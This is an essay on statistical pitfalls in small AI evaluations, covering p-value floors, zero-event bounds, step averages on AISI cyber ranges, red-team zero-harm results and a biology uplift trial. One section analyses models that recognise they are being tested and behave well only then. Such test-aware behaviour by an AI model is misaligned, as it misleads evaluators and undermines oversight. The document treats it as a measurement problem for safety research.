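AISI has results for many models on two ranges and on a larger suite of shorter tasks, and these results carry some information about one another. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) proposes analysing such data with hierarchical Bayesian models. The approach is related to the mixed models used for turns within runs, but it adds explicit priors and reports posterior distributions.

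For AISI's ranges, such a model might take the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = overall level + model effect + range effect,

where *p* is the probability of completing a run. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100 per cent. The model effects come from a common distribution whose spread the analysis estimates along with everything else. An estimate based on few runs is therefore pulled towards the average of all models, and one based on many runs hardly moves. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

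The early checkpoint, the later one and GPT-5.5 together finished 12 of 30 runs, or 40 per cent. In a simplified calculation where the common distribution has the weight of ten extra runs at that rate, the estimate for the early checkpoint rises from 30 to 35 per cent and the estimate for the later one falls from 60 to 50 per cent, which narrows the gap from 30 to 15 points. This is sensible if checkpoints usually differ little, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck. But three models are too few to estimate how much models differ, so the prior on that spread would largely determine the amount of pooling.

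*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested the approach on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could lead to false claims of differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability does not prove that the estimates are more accurate, because a prior stabilises estimates even when it pulls them in the wrong direction.

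HiBayES would be most useful to AISI for questions that involve many models and tasks at once, such as how much a larger token budget helps. In a comparison of six completions with three, it would mainly replace two separate priors with a more realistic shared one.

### What average steps add

A run that fails at the last step counts the same towards the completion rate as one that fails at the first, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. This was 22 of 32 for the early Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. According to the caption of AISI's chart, each of these models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Some older models had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their curves are less reliable above 10 million tokens.

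The average number of steps uses information from failed runs. Opus 4.6 never finished, and Fisher's exact test comparing 3 completions in 10 runs with 0 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.21, which is weak evidence. A difference of six steps between the averages might be clearer evidence. Graded scores like this are also commonly used when hardly any runs succeed, as a later section explains.

But the average depends partly on the completions. The early Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four-fifths of the gap between the two models comes from the three completions, so a report should not present the step average as independent confirmation of the higher completion count.

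Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on how much the runs varied. AISI's chart shades only the range from the lowest to the highest run, which is not a confidence interval. If the standard deviation were three steps in both groups, the seven unfinished Mythos Preview runs and the ten Opus 4.6 runs, a *t*-test for unequal variances would give a p-value of about 0.03. If it were five steps, the p-value would be about 0.06. A list of 20 step counts would let readers calculate the actual p-value.

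Each run provides only one observation, even when its steps are scored separately, because the steps form a chain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how an agent must link reconnaissance, exploitation, theft of credentials and movement between machines, in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. A run that gets stuck early usually loses every later step as well. Comparing individual steps, 220 of 320 with 160 of 320, gives a p-value of about one in a million, but it repeats the error of counting turns as runs.

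An average also counts every step equally. Moving from step 2 to step 8 may take much less skill than moving from step 16 to step 22, and one difficult step can stop many runs at the same point. If a new model gets past that step and the next five are easy, its average may rise by six although it has gained only one ability. The opposite problem arose when the early Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautions that the result does not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems.

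Reporting the share of runs that reached each of the nine milestones would show such obstacles. With ten runs per model, each share would have an interval as wide as those for the completions, and comparing two models at all nine milestones would take nine related tests. The evaluator would do better to choose one summary in advance, such as the number of milestones reached per run, and use the other figures to describe where the runs stopped.

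## A registered test that five pairs could not pass

With ten runs per model, as in the cyber-range comparison, a significance test is unlikely to detect any but a very large difference. With fewer observations, it may be unable to detect a difference of any size. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) committed to such a test before collecting any data and later disclosed the mistake.

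A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but with generic names such as "param_1". Asjad had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, replace these with descriptive names and measured how closely they matched the original programmer's. The model might infer the names from the code or recall them from similar functions in its training data. Asjad therefore gave it several versions of each function, including the decompiler's normal output and one with the names scrambled so that nobody could follow a value through the code. The difference between a function's scores on these two versions measures how much the model relied on the information that the scrambling removed.

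The registered rule required a p-value below 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five such pairs. The lowest p-value this test can give for five pairs is 0.0625, so no result could have met the rule. Asjad reports this in the paper's power analysis, calls it "a defect in our pre-registration, not a property of the data", and records the hypothesis as undecided.

### Counting the possible arrangements

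The signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If scrambling has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme results are five positive or five negative differences, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. The *smallest attainable p-value* for *n* pairs is

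2/2^*n*.

The size of the effect does not change this limit. Five differences of about 0.01 give the same p-value as five of about 0.5 if all have the same sign.

For two separate arms of *n* runs each, Fisher's exact test considers every way to choose which *n* of the 2*n* runs succeeded. Only two of these choices separate the arms completely, so the limit is

2/C(2*n*, *n*),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. Shuffling whole runs between arms has the same limit. The ten runs of the invented coding-agent study have 252 possible divisions, so no result could have given a p-value below 2/252.

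| *n* | Limit for *n* pairs | Limit for two separate arms of *n* runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

The smallest possible p-value is higher for paired data because the labels can be swapped only within each pair. Pairing is often still worthwhile because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but a two-sided test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5 per cent level.

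A *t*-test on the five differences has no such limit. If they averaged 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the p-value would be 0.011. That result depends on the assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution, which five values are too few to check.

When the smallest attainable p-value is below 0.05, a significant result is possible but not necessarily likely. With six pairs, a significant result requires all six differences to have the same sign. If each pair had an 80 per cent chance of favouring the normal input, all six would do so only 26 per cent of the time.

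### An effect that disappeared at 25 functions

Asjad registered an extension to 12 functions and then to the full set of 25 textbook functions. Decompiler names contain hints about data types, such as "iVar" for a signed integer. In one comparison that looked promising along the way, Asjad tested whether removing these hints made the model's names worse.

| Functions | Average benefit of the type hints | Signed-rank p-value |
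|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.060 | cannot be below 0.0625 |
| 12 | +0.054 | 0.021 |
| 25 | −0.005 | 0.65 |

The benefit at 12 functions was about a third of the distance between chance and an acceptable synonym, so it would have mattered if it were real. The averages imply that the 13 functions added last had a mean difference of about −0.06. In a similar comparison on newly written functions, the difference fell from +0.031 (p = 0.034) at 12 functions to +0.019 (p = 0.123) at 20. Asjad promised in advance to report a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one, and describes both effects as "gone, not merely unconfirmed".

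Neither comparison was registered as primary. They were two of six comparisons, and neither would have remained significant after correction for six tests. Testing at 12 functions and again at 25 also gives each comparison two chances of a false positive, which raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. The test at five functions did not add to that rate because it could never have been significant.

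The bootstrap interval for the type hints at five functions, 0.007 to 0.132, excluded zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If all five differences have the same sign, every resample has an average with that sign, so the interval must exclude zero. With no effect, all five differences share a sign in one study out of 16, which gives the bootstrap a false-positive rate of at least 6.25 per cent. The signed-rank test avoids that rate only because it can never reach significance with five pairs.

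### Pairs with the same result on both sides

When the outcome is yes or no, the smallest possible two-sided p-value can be high even with many pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact McNemar test uses only the *discordant* pairs, in which the two results differ. If the arms are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, so the smallest possible p-value with *d* discordant pairs is 2/2^*d*.

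Asjad also checked whether the code still passed its own test, using 25 functions at five compiler settings. The decompiler's output passed in 77 of 125 cases and the refined version in 75, and the two differed in only four cases. Those four split three to one, which gives a p-value of 0.63. Even a split of four to zero would have given 0.125.

Asjad concludes that this comparison had almost no power to detect a moderate effect. But if refinement had broken many functions, more pairs would have been discordant. The pairs with equal results add nothing to the test, but they narrow the interval for the difference in pass rates. If the 125 pairs were independent, that interval would run from about 2 points in favour of refinement to 5 points against it. The real interval is probably wider, because the pairs come from 25 functions.

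*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a comparison with the same limit, using eight pieces of code that each contained a planted defect. An AI reviewer found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts when it made two passes and in 14 of 24 when it made one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.017 if all attempts are independent, but each method was tried three times on each piece of code. When the results are compared by piece of code, two passes did better on five, equally well on three and worse on none, which gives a p-value of 0.0625.

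Kwon also notes that six wins without a loss would have been significant, but that this result would have had an 80 per cent chance only if two passes won on about 80 per cent of the cases and tied on the rest. Kwon estimates that 12 to 25 cases are needed and that more attempts on the same eight would not help.

### Twenty tests and a threshold of 0.0025

Correcting for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold but not the smallest p-value that a given number of runs can produce. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 20 tests require a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With five runs per arm, the p-value from Fisher's test cannot go below 0.008. Reaching the threshold takes at least six runs per arm, and with six, every run must succeed in one arm and fail in the other. A two-sided paired test needs at least ten pairs.

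Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, compared two versions of an agent that assigns electric vehicles to charging stations. They used seven pairs of runs and 24 tests, with a first corrected threshold of 0.0021. They point out that their lowest p-value, 0.031, is well above this threshold. The lowest p-value that seven pairs can produce, 0.016, is also well above it, so no comparison could have passed. With seven pairs, a comparison can pass only if the correction covers at most three tests. Moumni and colleagues rightly treat the result as insufficient evidence of an effect, not as evidence that there was none.

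*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) had enough independent units for a correction of this size. Panossian asked two GPT models to turn short verbal theories, such as an account of how people trace the source of a memory, into small programs. Some prompts gave the theory in connected prose, and others gave the same statements as labelled instructions. Panossian tested whether the labelled format made the two models' programs behave more alike.

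Each of the 16 blocks had one set of prompts in each format, and a public random number determined which set got which format. The models wrote 320 programs, but Panossian counts only the 16 blocks as independent. The one-sided test goes through all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. There were 20 registered tests, because each of five tests was applied to two kinds of challenge under two scoring methods.

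One of them passed the corrected threshold of 0.0025. The two models' programs were more alike under the labelled format in 14 of 16 blocks, with a p-value of 82/65,536, or 0.00125. Without the block that had the largest effect, the p-value is 82/32,768, or 0.0025024. Panossian writes that the result survives this check. That is true at the 5 per cent level, but the result misses the corrected threshold by a single assignment.

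The second scoring method gave a p-value of 0.028 for the same comparison and an effect below the registered minimum. Panossian had required success on 27 criteria under both methods and therefore reports the hypothesis as not supported. Five blocks are enough for a one-sided test at 0.05, but a trial with fewer than nine could not have produced even the one result that passed, because its threshold was 0.0025.

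### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to add runs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares models trained with a correct answer key and models trained with a key that a language model wrote. After three training runs per arm, every model trained with the correct key scored higher than every model trained with the other key, but an unpaired test of that size cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With three more runs per arm, the groups were still fully separated, and the lowest possible p-value fell to 0.002. Such an extension is safest if the evaluator fixes its size in advance and tests only once at the end. For Asjad, extending the evaluation to all functions cost $1.04 in model calls, but only 25 functions were available.

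A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, to 0.031 for five pairs. Asjad could have justified one, since scrambling the input should make the names worse. But the evaluator then cannot claim an effect in the other direction, however large. Choosing the direction after seeing the data doubles the false-positive rate.

For yes-or-no results in separate arms, Boschloo's test can reach a lower p-value than Fisher's. Its minimum is 2/4^*n* with *n* runs per arm, which is 0.031 for three runs and 0.002 for five. The test assumes that all runs are independent and that the success rate is constant within each arm, and three runs are too few to check this.

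The *mid-p* value counts only half the probability of the observed result. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, seven discordant pairs favour one side and one favours the other, giving an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5 per cent. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it over the exact test in every situation.

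Their finding depends on the number of discordant pairs varying from study to study, so it does not apply to Asjad's design, where five pairs would nearly always give five nonzero differences. If all five had the same sign, mid-p would lower the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031, and the result would count as significant. With no effect, this would happen 6.25 per cent of the time.

When there are many yes-or-no tests, Tarone's procedure can recover some of the power lost to correcting for multiple comparisons. As *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* explains, a test that cannot reach the threshold cannot produce a false positive, so the correction need not count it. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 comparisons with five runs per arm, and exactly five of the ten runs show the behaviour in only six comparisons. The smallest possible p-value is 0.008 for those six and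 at least 0.048 for the other 14. The evaluator may then divide 0.05 by six instead of 20, and a perfect separation between the arms passes the new threshold of 0.0083. The evaluator must select the six from the total number of runs that showed the behaviour, without looking at which arm those runs came from.

The last option is to report an estimate without a significance rule. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which deals with small improvements measured on three to five seeds, recommends reporting the differences across seeds. Nadaf sets a minimum effect size in advance and, when few rearrangements are possible, uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence. With five pairs, an evaluator can list all five differences and give the range from lowest to highest. If the pairs are independent, that range contains the true median difference 93.75 per cent of the time. This approach sets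 no fixed limit on false positives, so readers must judge whether the differences are large and consistent enough to justify another study.

### Too few pairs or an endpoint near zero

Asjad's five pairs were too few, but the endpoint could show a difference. The model's names scored clearly above chance, so scrambling could lower the scores, and a sixth pair would have made significance possible. A sixth pair would change little with a *floor effect*, where the endpoint is so close to zero in every arm that it cannot show a difference. The "memorization floor" in the paper's title is the part of the naming gain that survives scrambling.

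An evaluator can calculate the smallest attainable p-value for a given number of runs before starting, but a floor effect may become visible only in the results. In Fisher's test, a floor effect also raises that minimum. *CALDERA*, a paper on genetic variants in bacteria, explains that the minimum depends only on the totals, which here are the number of runs in each arm and the number of successes overall. With five runs per arm, the p-value can reach 0.008 only if five of the ten runs succeed. If two succeed, it is at least 0.44, and if one succeeds, it is always 1. Even with 100 runs per arm, five successes that all occur in one arm give a p-value of 0.059.

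Asjad also registered a program that checks whether two pieces of code are equivalent as the main measure of correctness. Only 9.2 per cent of the pairs it could score were informative, against a registered minimum of 20 per cent, and three of the six hypotheses became untestable. Adding more functions would not have solved this problem. Asjad notes that trying the checker on one heavily optimised function before registration would have exposed it in an afternoon.

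## No successes in 141 trials: what a zero count supports

An event that never occurs in an experiment may still have a substantial true rate. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied agents with long-term memory. One arm had 360 runs, which Leong calls trials, with 30 in each of 12 task configurations. The endpoint was whether a certain kind of tool call appeared before the agent's final action. Only 141 of the runs met the conditions for this endpoint, and none of them contained such a call.

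If the 141 runs are independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the event's rate is 0 to 2.7 per cent. But the runs came from only nine configurations, and with the configuration as the unit of analysis, the interval is 0 to 30 per cent. Leong first published the 2.7 per cent upper limit and later replaced it, because whether the event occurs depends mainly on the configuration and hardly varies between runs of the same configuration.

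### The upper bound and the rule of three

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs. The probability that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability reaches 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* set it out, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

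| Runs without an event | Upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) | Rule of three | Upper end of the two-sided exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.2% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero, but only when the study has more than 30 patients. With fewer runs, the rule overstates the bound, and the exact formula is just as easy to use. For 99 per cent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the exact formula and the approximation becomes 4.6/*n*.

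The last column is higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). Either limit is acceptable if the report identifies it as one-sided or two-sided. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 300 independent runs without an event to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

An upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. If one agent has no failures in 10 runs and another has none in 100, their upper bounds are 26 and 3 per cent, but these differ only because the number of runs does. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using such bounds to compare interventions, and adds that combining them makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if each of a task's ten steps succeeded in all of the same 100 runs, adding the ten bounds would suggest a failure rate of up to 30 per cent, whereas the 100 complete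 runs without a failure give a bound of 3 per cent.

With few runs, a Bayesian upper limit depends on the prior. After ten runs without an event, a uniform prior gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 24 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, also commonly used when an analyst claims no prior knowledge, gives 17 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using what is already known about the event to choose the prior. That helps when similar agents have been tested before, but readers need to see the evidence behind the prior.

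### Why zeros cannot show how dependent the runs are

The right upper limit for Leong's arm is between 2.7 and 30 per cent, depending on how strongly runs of the same configuration resemble each other. This intraclass correlation cannot be estimated from the data because every result is zero, so the variance between configurations and the total variance are both zero and their ratio is 0/0. Resampling whole configurations does not help, because every resample contains only zeros and the bootstrap interval is 0 to 0.

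Suppose the true rate is 5 per cent. If all 141 runs are independent, the chance of seeing no event is 0.95¹⁴¹, or 0.07 per cent. If each of the nine configurations either always or never produces the event, the chance is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. The data would be the same in both cases, so information about the correlation has to come from elsewhere, such as a similar arm in which the event sometimes occurred. Leong's comparison arm could not provide it because the event occurred in all 80 qualifying runs.

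Leong therefore calculates the effective sample size, the equivalent number of independent runs, for several assumed correlations. The nine configurations supplied 30, 30, 30, 28, 14, 4, 3, 1 and 1 qualifying runs. For the configuration size in the design effect, Leong uses the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total, which is 26.3. An earlier draft used the average size of 15.7, which understated the design effect because most runs came from a few large configurations.

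| Assumed intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | Leong's upper limit | Upper limit from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 39.9 | 8.8% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 19.3 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 5.4 | 42% | 34% |

The last column uses a *beta-binomial* model, as Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur points out that the design effect is an approximation for variances, and that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough method. The beta-binomial model gives each configuration its own rate, drawn from a common distribution. For Leong's nine configurations, the resulting upper limits are lower because even one or two runs of a configuration are some evidence against a high rate. With a correlation of 1, using the model is equivalent to having nine observations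 instead of 5.4.

The model assumes that configurations with many qualifying runs have the same rates, on average, as those with few. Four configurations supplied 118 of the 141 runs, so Leong's more cautious limits are useful if this assumption is doubtful. With either method, the upper limit depends far more on the assumed correlation than on the number of runs.

### A limit of 20 per cent that needed 16 configurations

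Before collecting the data, Leong had registered two requirements for this arm: at least ten contributing configurations and an upper limit of no more than 20 per cent. With nine configurations, the arm was one short of the first requirement. It could never have met the second. For zero events, the upper Wilson limit simplifies to

*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96,

which falls below 20 per cent only at *n* = 16. The design had 12 configurations, and even if all 12 had contributed, the limit would have been 24 per cent. As with Asjad's five pairs, a short calculation before registration would have exposed the problem.

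The shortage was hard to see because the design appeared to have 36 configurations. One factor was meant to vary how similar the stored material was to the task, but it had no effect in the software, so each real configuration appeared three times under different labels. In the original, smaller sample, Leong had counted 19 contributing configurations, which would have given an upper limit of 17 per cent. The correct count was seven, which gave a limit of 35 per cent.

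Leong then extended the arm from 34 qualifying runs to 141, but the number of contributing configurations rose only from seven to nine. The upper limit calculated from configurations fell only from 35 to 30 per cent. An earlier draft reported a large gain in precision because it treated the runs as independent, which lowered the limit from 10.2 to 2.7 per cent.

Other arms of the study had a registered limit of 10 per cent, and meeting it requires 35 configurations without an event. None met it. Two arms pooled after the fact would have passed, with no events in 112 runs from 35 configurations and a limit of 9.9 per cent. Leong reports this result but does not count it as a success, because the registered limit applied to each arm separately.

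### Kaur's theorem on zero-harm results

Safety evaluations often aim for zero harmful outputs. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce such outputs, and developers may cite a test with none as evidence of safety. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much such a result should change a reader's mind.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, each prompt has a probability *p* of producing harm. Under acceptable risk, the probability is *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. After *n* independent prompts without harm, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by the likelihood ratio

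Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With *p* = 1 per cent and *r* = 0.5, zero successes on all 520 would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is hardly any evidence if *p* is 0.1 per cent, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.77.

Kaur then fixes the largest affordable number of prompts, *N*, and a threshold τ that Λ must reach. The lowest rate at which a zero can meet this standard is approximately

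*p*ₘᵢₙ = −ln τ/(*N*(1 − *r*)).

Above this rate, a feasible number of prompts is enough, but below it no zero-harm result can reach the threshold, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 prompts, *r* = 0.5 and a requirement to halve the odds, the rate is about 1.4 harms per 100,000 prompts.

The argument is strong because it depends on little more than the expected number of harms. At that boundary, we would expect 1.4 harms in all 141 trials at the elevated rate and 0.7 at the acceptable rate, so a zero is unsurprising under both. Summarizing the same outputs better cannot change this, but a more sensitive scorer might, because it would detect more harm and so raise *p*.

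The theorem also supports modest claims from ordinary benchmarks. If the true harm rate were 1 per cent, it would take 299 independent prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would take 2,995.

Kaur also argues that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If elevated risk means a failure rate of 1 per cent, a clean test of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But elevated risk would then produce about five failures on average, so a single failure would also favour acceptable risk.

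### What depends on the threshold

Where the boundary lies depends on choices that the data cannot settle. These are the boundaries for 100,000 prompts, in harms per 100,000:

| Required reduction in the odds | Acceptable rate is half the elevated rate | Acceptable rate is a tenth of the elevated rate |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| By a factor of 10 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| By a factor of 100 | 9.2 | 5.1 |

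Kaur derives the threshold from the harm each error would cause and the prior odds of elevated risk. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, a zero count must reduce the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 100. At an elevated rate of 0.01 per cent, that takes 92,097 prompts. A regulator who starts with odds of ten to one against elevated risk needs only 46,049. Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same test is adequate without either making a mistake.

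The evidence from a zero count weakens gradually as the rate falls below the boundary. If the threshold requires halving the odds, a zero count at half the boundary rate still multiplies them by about 0.71. This counts as uninformative in the theorem only because of the chosen threshold, and other evidence could supply the rest of the reduction.

Kaur describes *p* as the rate at which a category of harm occurs, but in the formula it is the rate that the evaluator wants to rule out. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the evaluator can rule out rates above 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the true rate is one in a million. The impossibility result matters for harms so severe that a rate of one in 100,000 would be too high.

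### Dependent trials and models that suspect a test

Both halves of the theorem assume roughly independent trials. Many benchmarks use variations of a few templates, which makes a zero count more likely at any given success rate and so raises the boundary. In an adaptive attack, where a tester bases each prompt on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

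Such a campaign can still be more informative than a large benchmark. If it would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Real ones are hard to obtain because testers would have to try the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and estimate how often it succeeds against an acceptable model.

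If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the count measures only its behaviour under test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of the prompts as a test and behaves well on those. If its harm rate in use is 1 per cent, its rate in the test is 0.2 per cent, and the evaluator needs five times as many prompts to detect the harm.

The problem is worse if the model recognises the evaluation as a whole. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an unsafe model does so and behaves well throughout, it will produce a zero at least 20 per cent of the time. A zero can then reduce the odds of elevated risk by at most a factor of five, however many prompts are used. If the model always recognises the evaluation, a zero is no evidence. Kaur makes the general point that when one decision by the model governs all its answers, there is a limit to how much information more answers can add. A reference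 model that does not hide its abilities would also make the test look more sensitive than it is.

### Sentences for reporting a zero

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a zero count to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the event, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A report on agents should also state how many runs gave the event a real chance to occur, since an agent may avoid an action only because it can't get far enough to attempt it. The examples below use Leong's data, the invented study of the coding agent and a hypothetical red-team test.

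| Incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|
| "The event does not occur in this arm." | "The event occurred in none of the 141 qualifying runs, which came from nine configurations." |
| "The event's rate is below 2.7 per cent." | "With the configuration as the unit of analysis, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 0 to 30 per cent. It would be 0 to 2.7 per cent if all 141 runs were independent." |
| "Four times as many runs made the result four times as precise." | "The additional runs raised the number of contributing configurations from seven to nine and lowered the upper limit from 35 to 30 per cent." |
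| "The notice stopped the agent from logging in to the database." | "The agent logged in to the database in none of five notice runs and one of five plain runs. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound for notice runs is 45 per cent." |
| "The model is safe, because 520 attack prompts produced no harmful output." | "The scorer judged none of the 520 outputs harmful. If the prompts are independent, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 0.57 per cent for prompts of this kind under test conditions." |

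## Five per cent success in both arms: a primary endpoint close to zero

An endpoint may occur but still be too rare for a comparison. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Although the trial tested people, an agent evaluation where hardly any run succeeds has the same statistical problem. In one arm, 76 people could use the internet, and in the other, 77 people could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models date from mid-2025, so the results do not show how much later models would help.

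The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The primary endpoint was success on all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved it. A one-sided Fisher's test, which tested only for a benefit from the models, gave a p-value of 0.76.

### Nine completions among 153 people

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have reduced completion to a quarter of its rate or more than doubled it. This is a floor effect. With *a* completions among *n*₁ people in one arm and *b* among *n*₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

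√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂).

With four and five completions, 1/*a* and 1/*b* dominate, and the 144 people who did not finish hardly affect the interval's width. The published interval, which comes from a slightly different method, extends by a factor of about 3.3 on either side of the estimate. For a rare event split evenly between the arms, reducing that factor to two takes about 32 events in total, regardless of the number of participants or runs.

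The interval for the difference in rates is much more informative, running from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favour of the models. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 21.6 points. The data rule out a gain of that size under the trial's conditions, but not a doubling of a low rate. Reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out both facts, so a report should give both intervals.

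A significant result was possible, but it would have required at least eight of the nine completions to be in the model arm. A split of seven to two gives a one-sided p-value of 0.09.

### Why the planned power was lost

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet arm and 40.4 per cent of the model arm to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given 90 per cent power. The table compares their assumptions for each task with the results, calculated from the published differences and ratios.

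| Core task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, observed | Model arm, assumed | Model arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The assumed success rate for cell culture without models was nearly right, but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. Because the primary endpoint required success on all three, one such task was enough to bring it close to zero. Specialists and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 per cent success for the full sequence.

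After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power from the completion rate in the internet arm. They report 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise completion from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent, and 73 per cent power for an odds ratio of 3. An exact calculation for the one-sided Fisher's test gives lower power, about 24 and 59 per cent. Even a standard test of two proportions would need about 320 people per arm to detect the smaller effect with 80 per cent power.

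### Better results on the secondary endpoints

The secondary endpoints look more favourable to the models. In the model arm, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55 per cent in the internet arm (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the p-value was 0.025. This analysis excludes people after randomization, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. Hong and colleagues did not correct any of these tests for multiple comparisons, a problem the next section discusses.

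They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model arm than in the other arm completed each step, except for the last step of molecular cloning. Like the steps of AISI's cyber range, these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence. In molecular cloning, more people with models reached the registered intermediate milestone (29 against 24 per cent), but fewer finished the task (16 against 18 per cent).

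A statistical model fitted to all five tasks after the results were known estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the primary ratio happens to have the same upper limit, but it describes a different quantity. About 217 of the 279 task successes came from cell culture and an introductory pipetting task, where most people succeeded anyway. The estimate therefore provides little information about the difficult tasks that kept the primary endpoint near zero.

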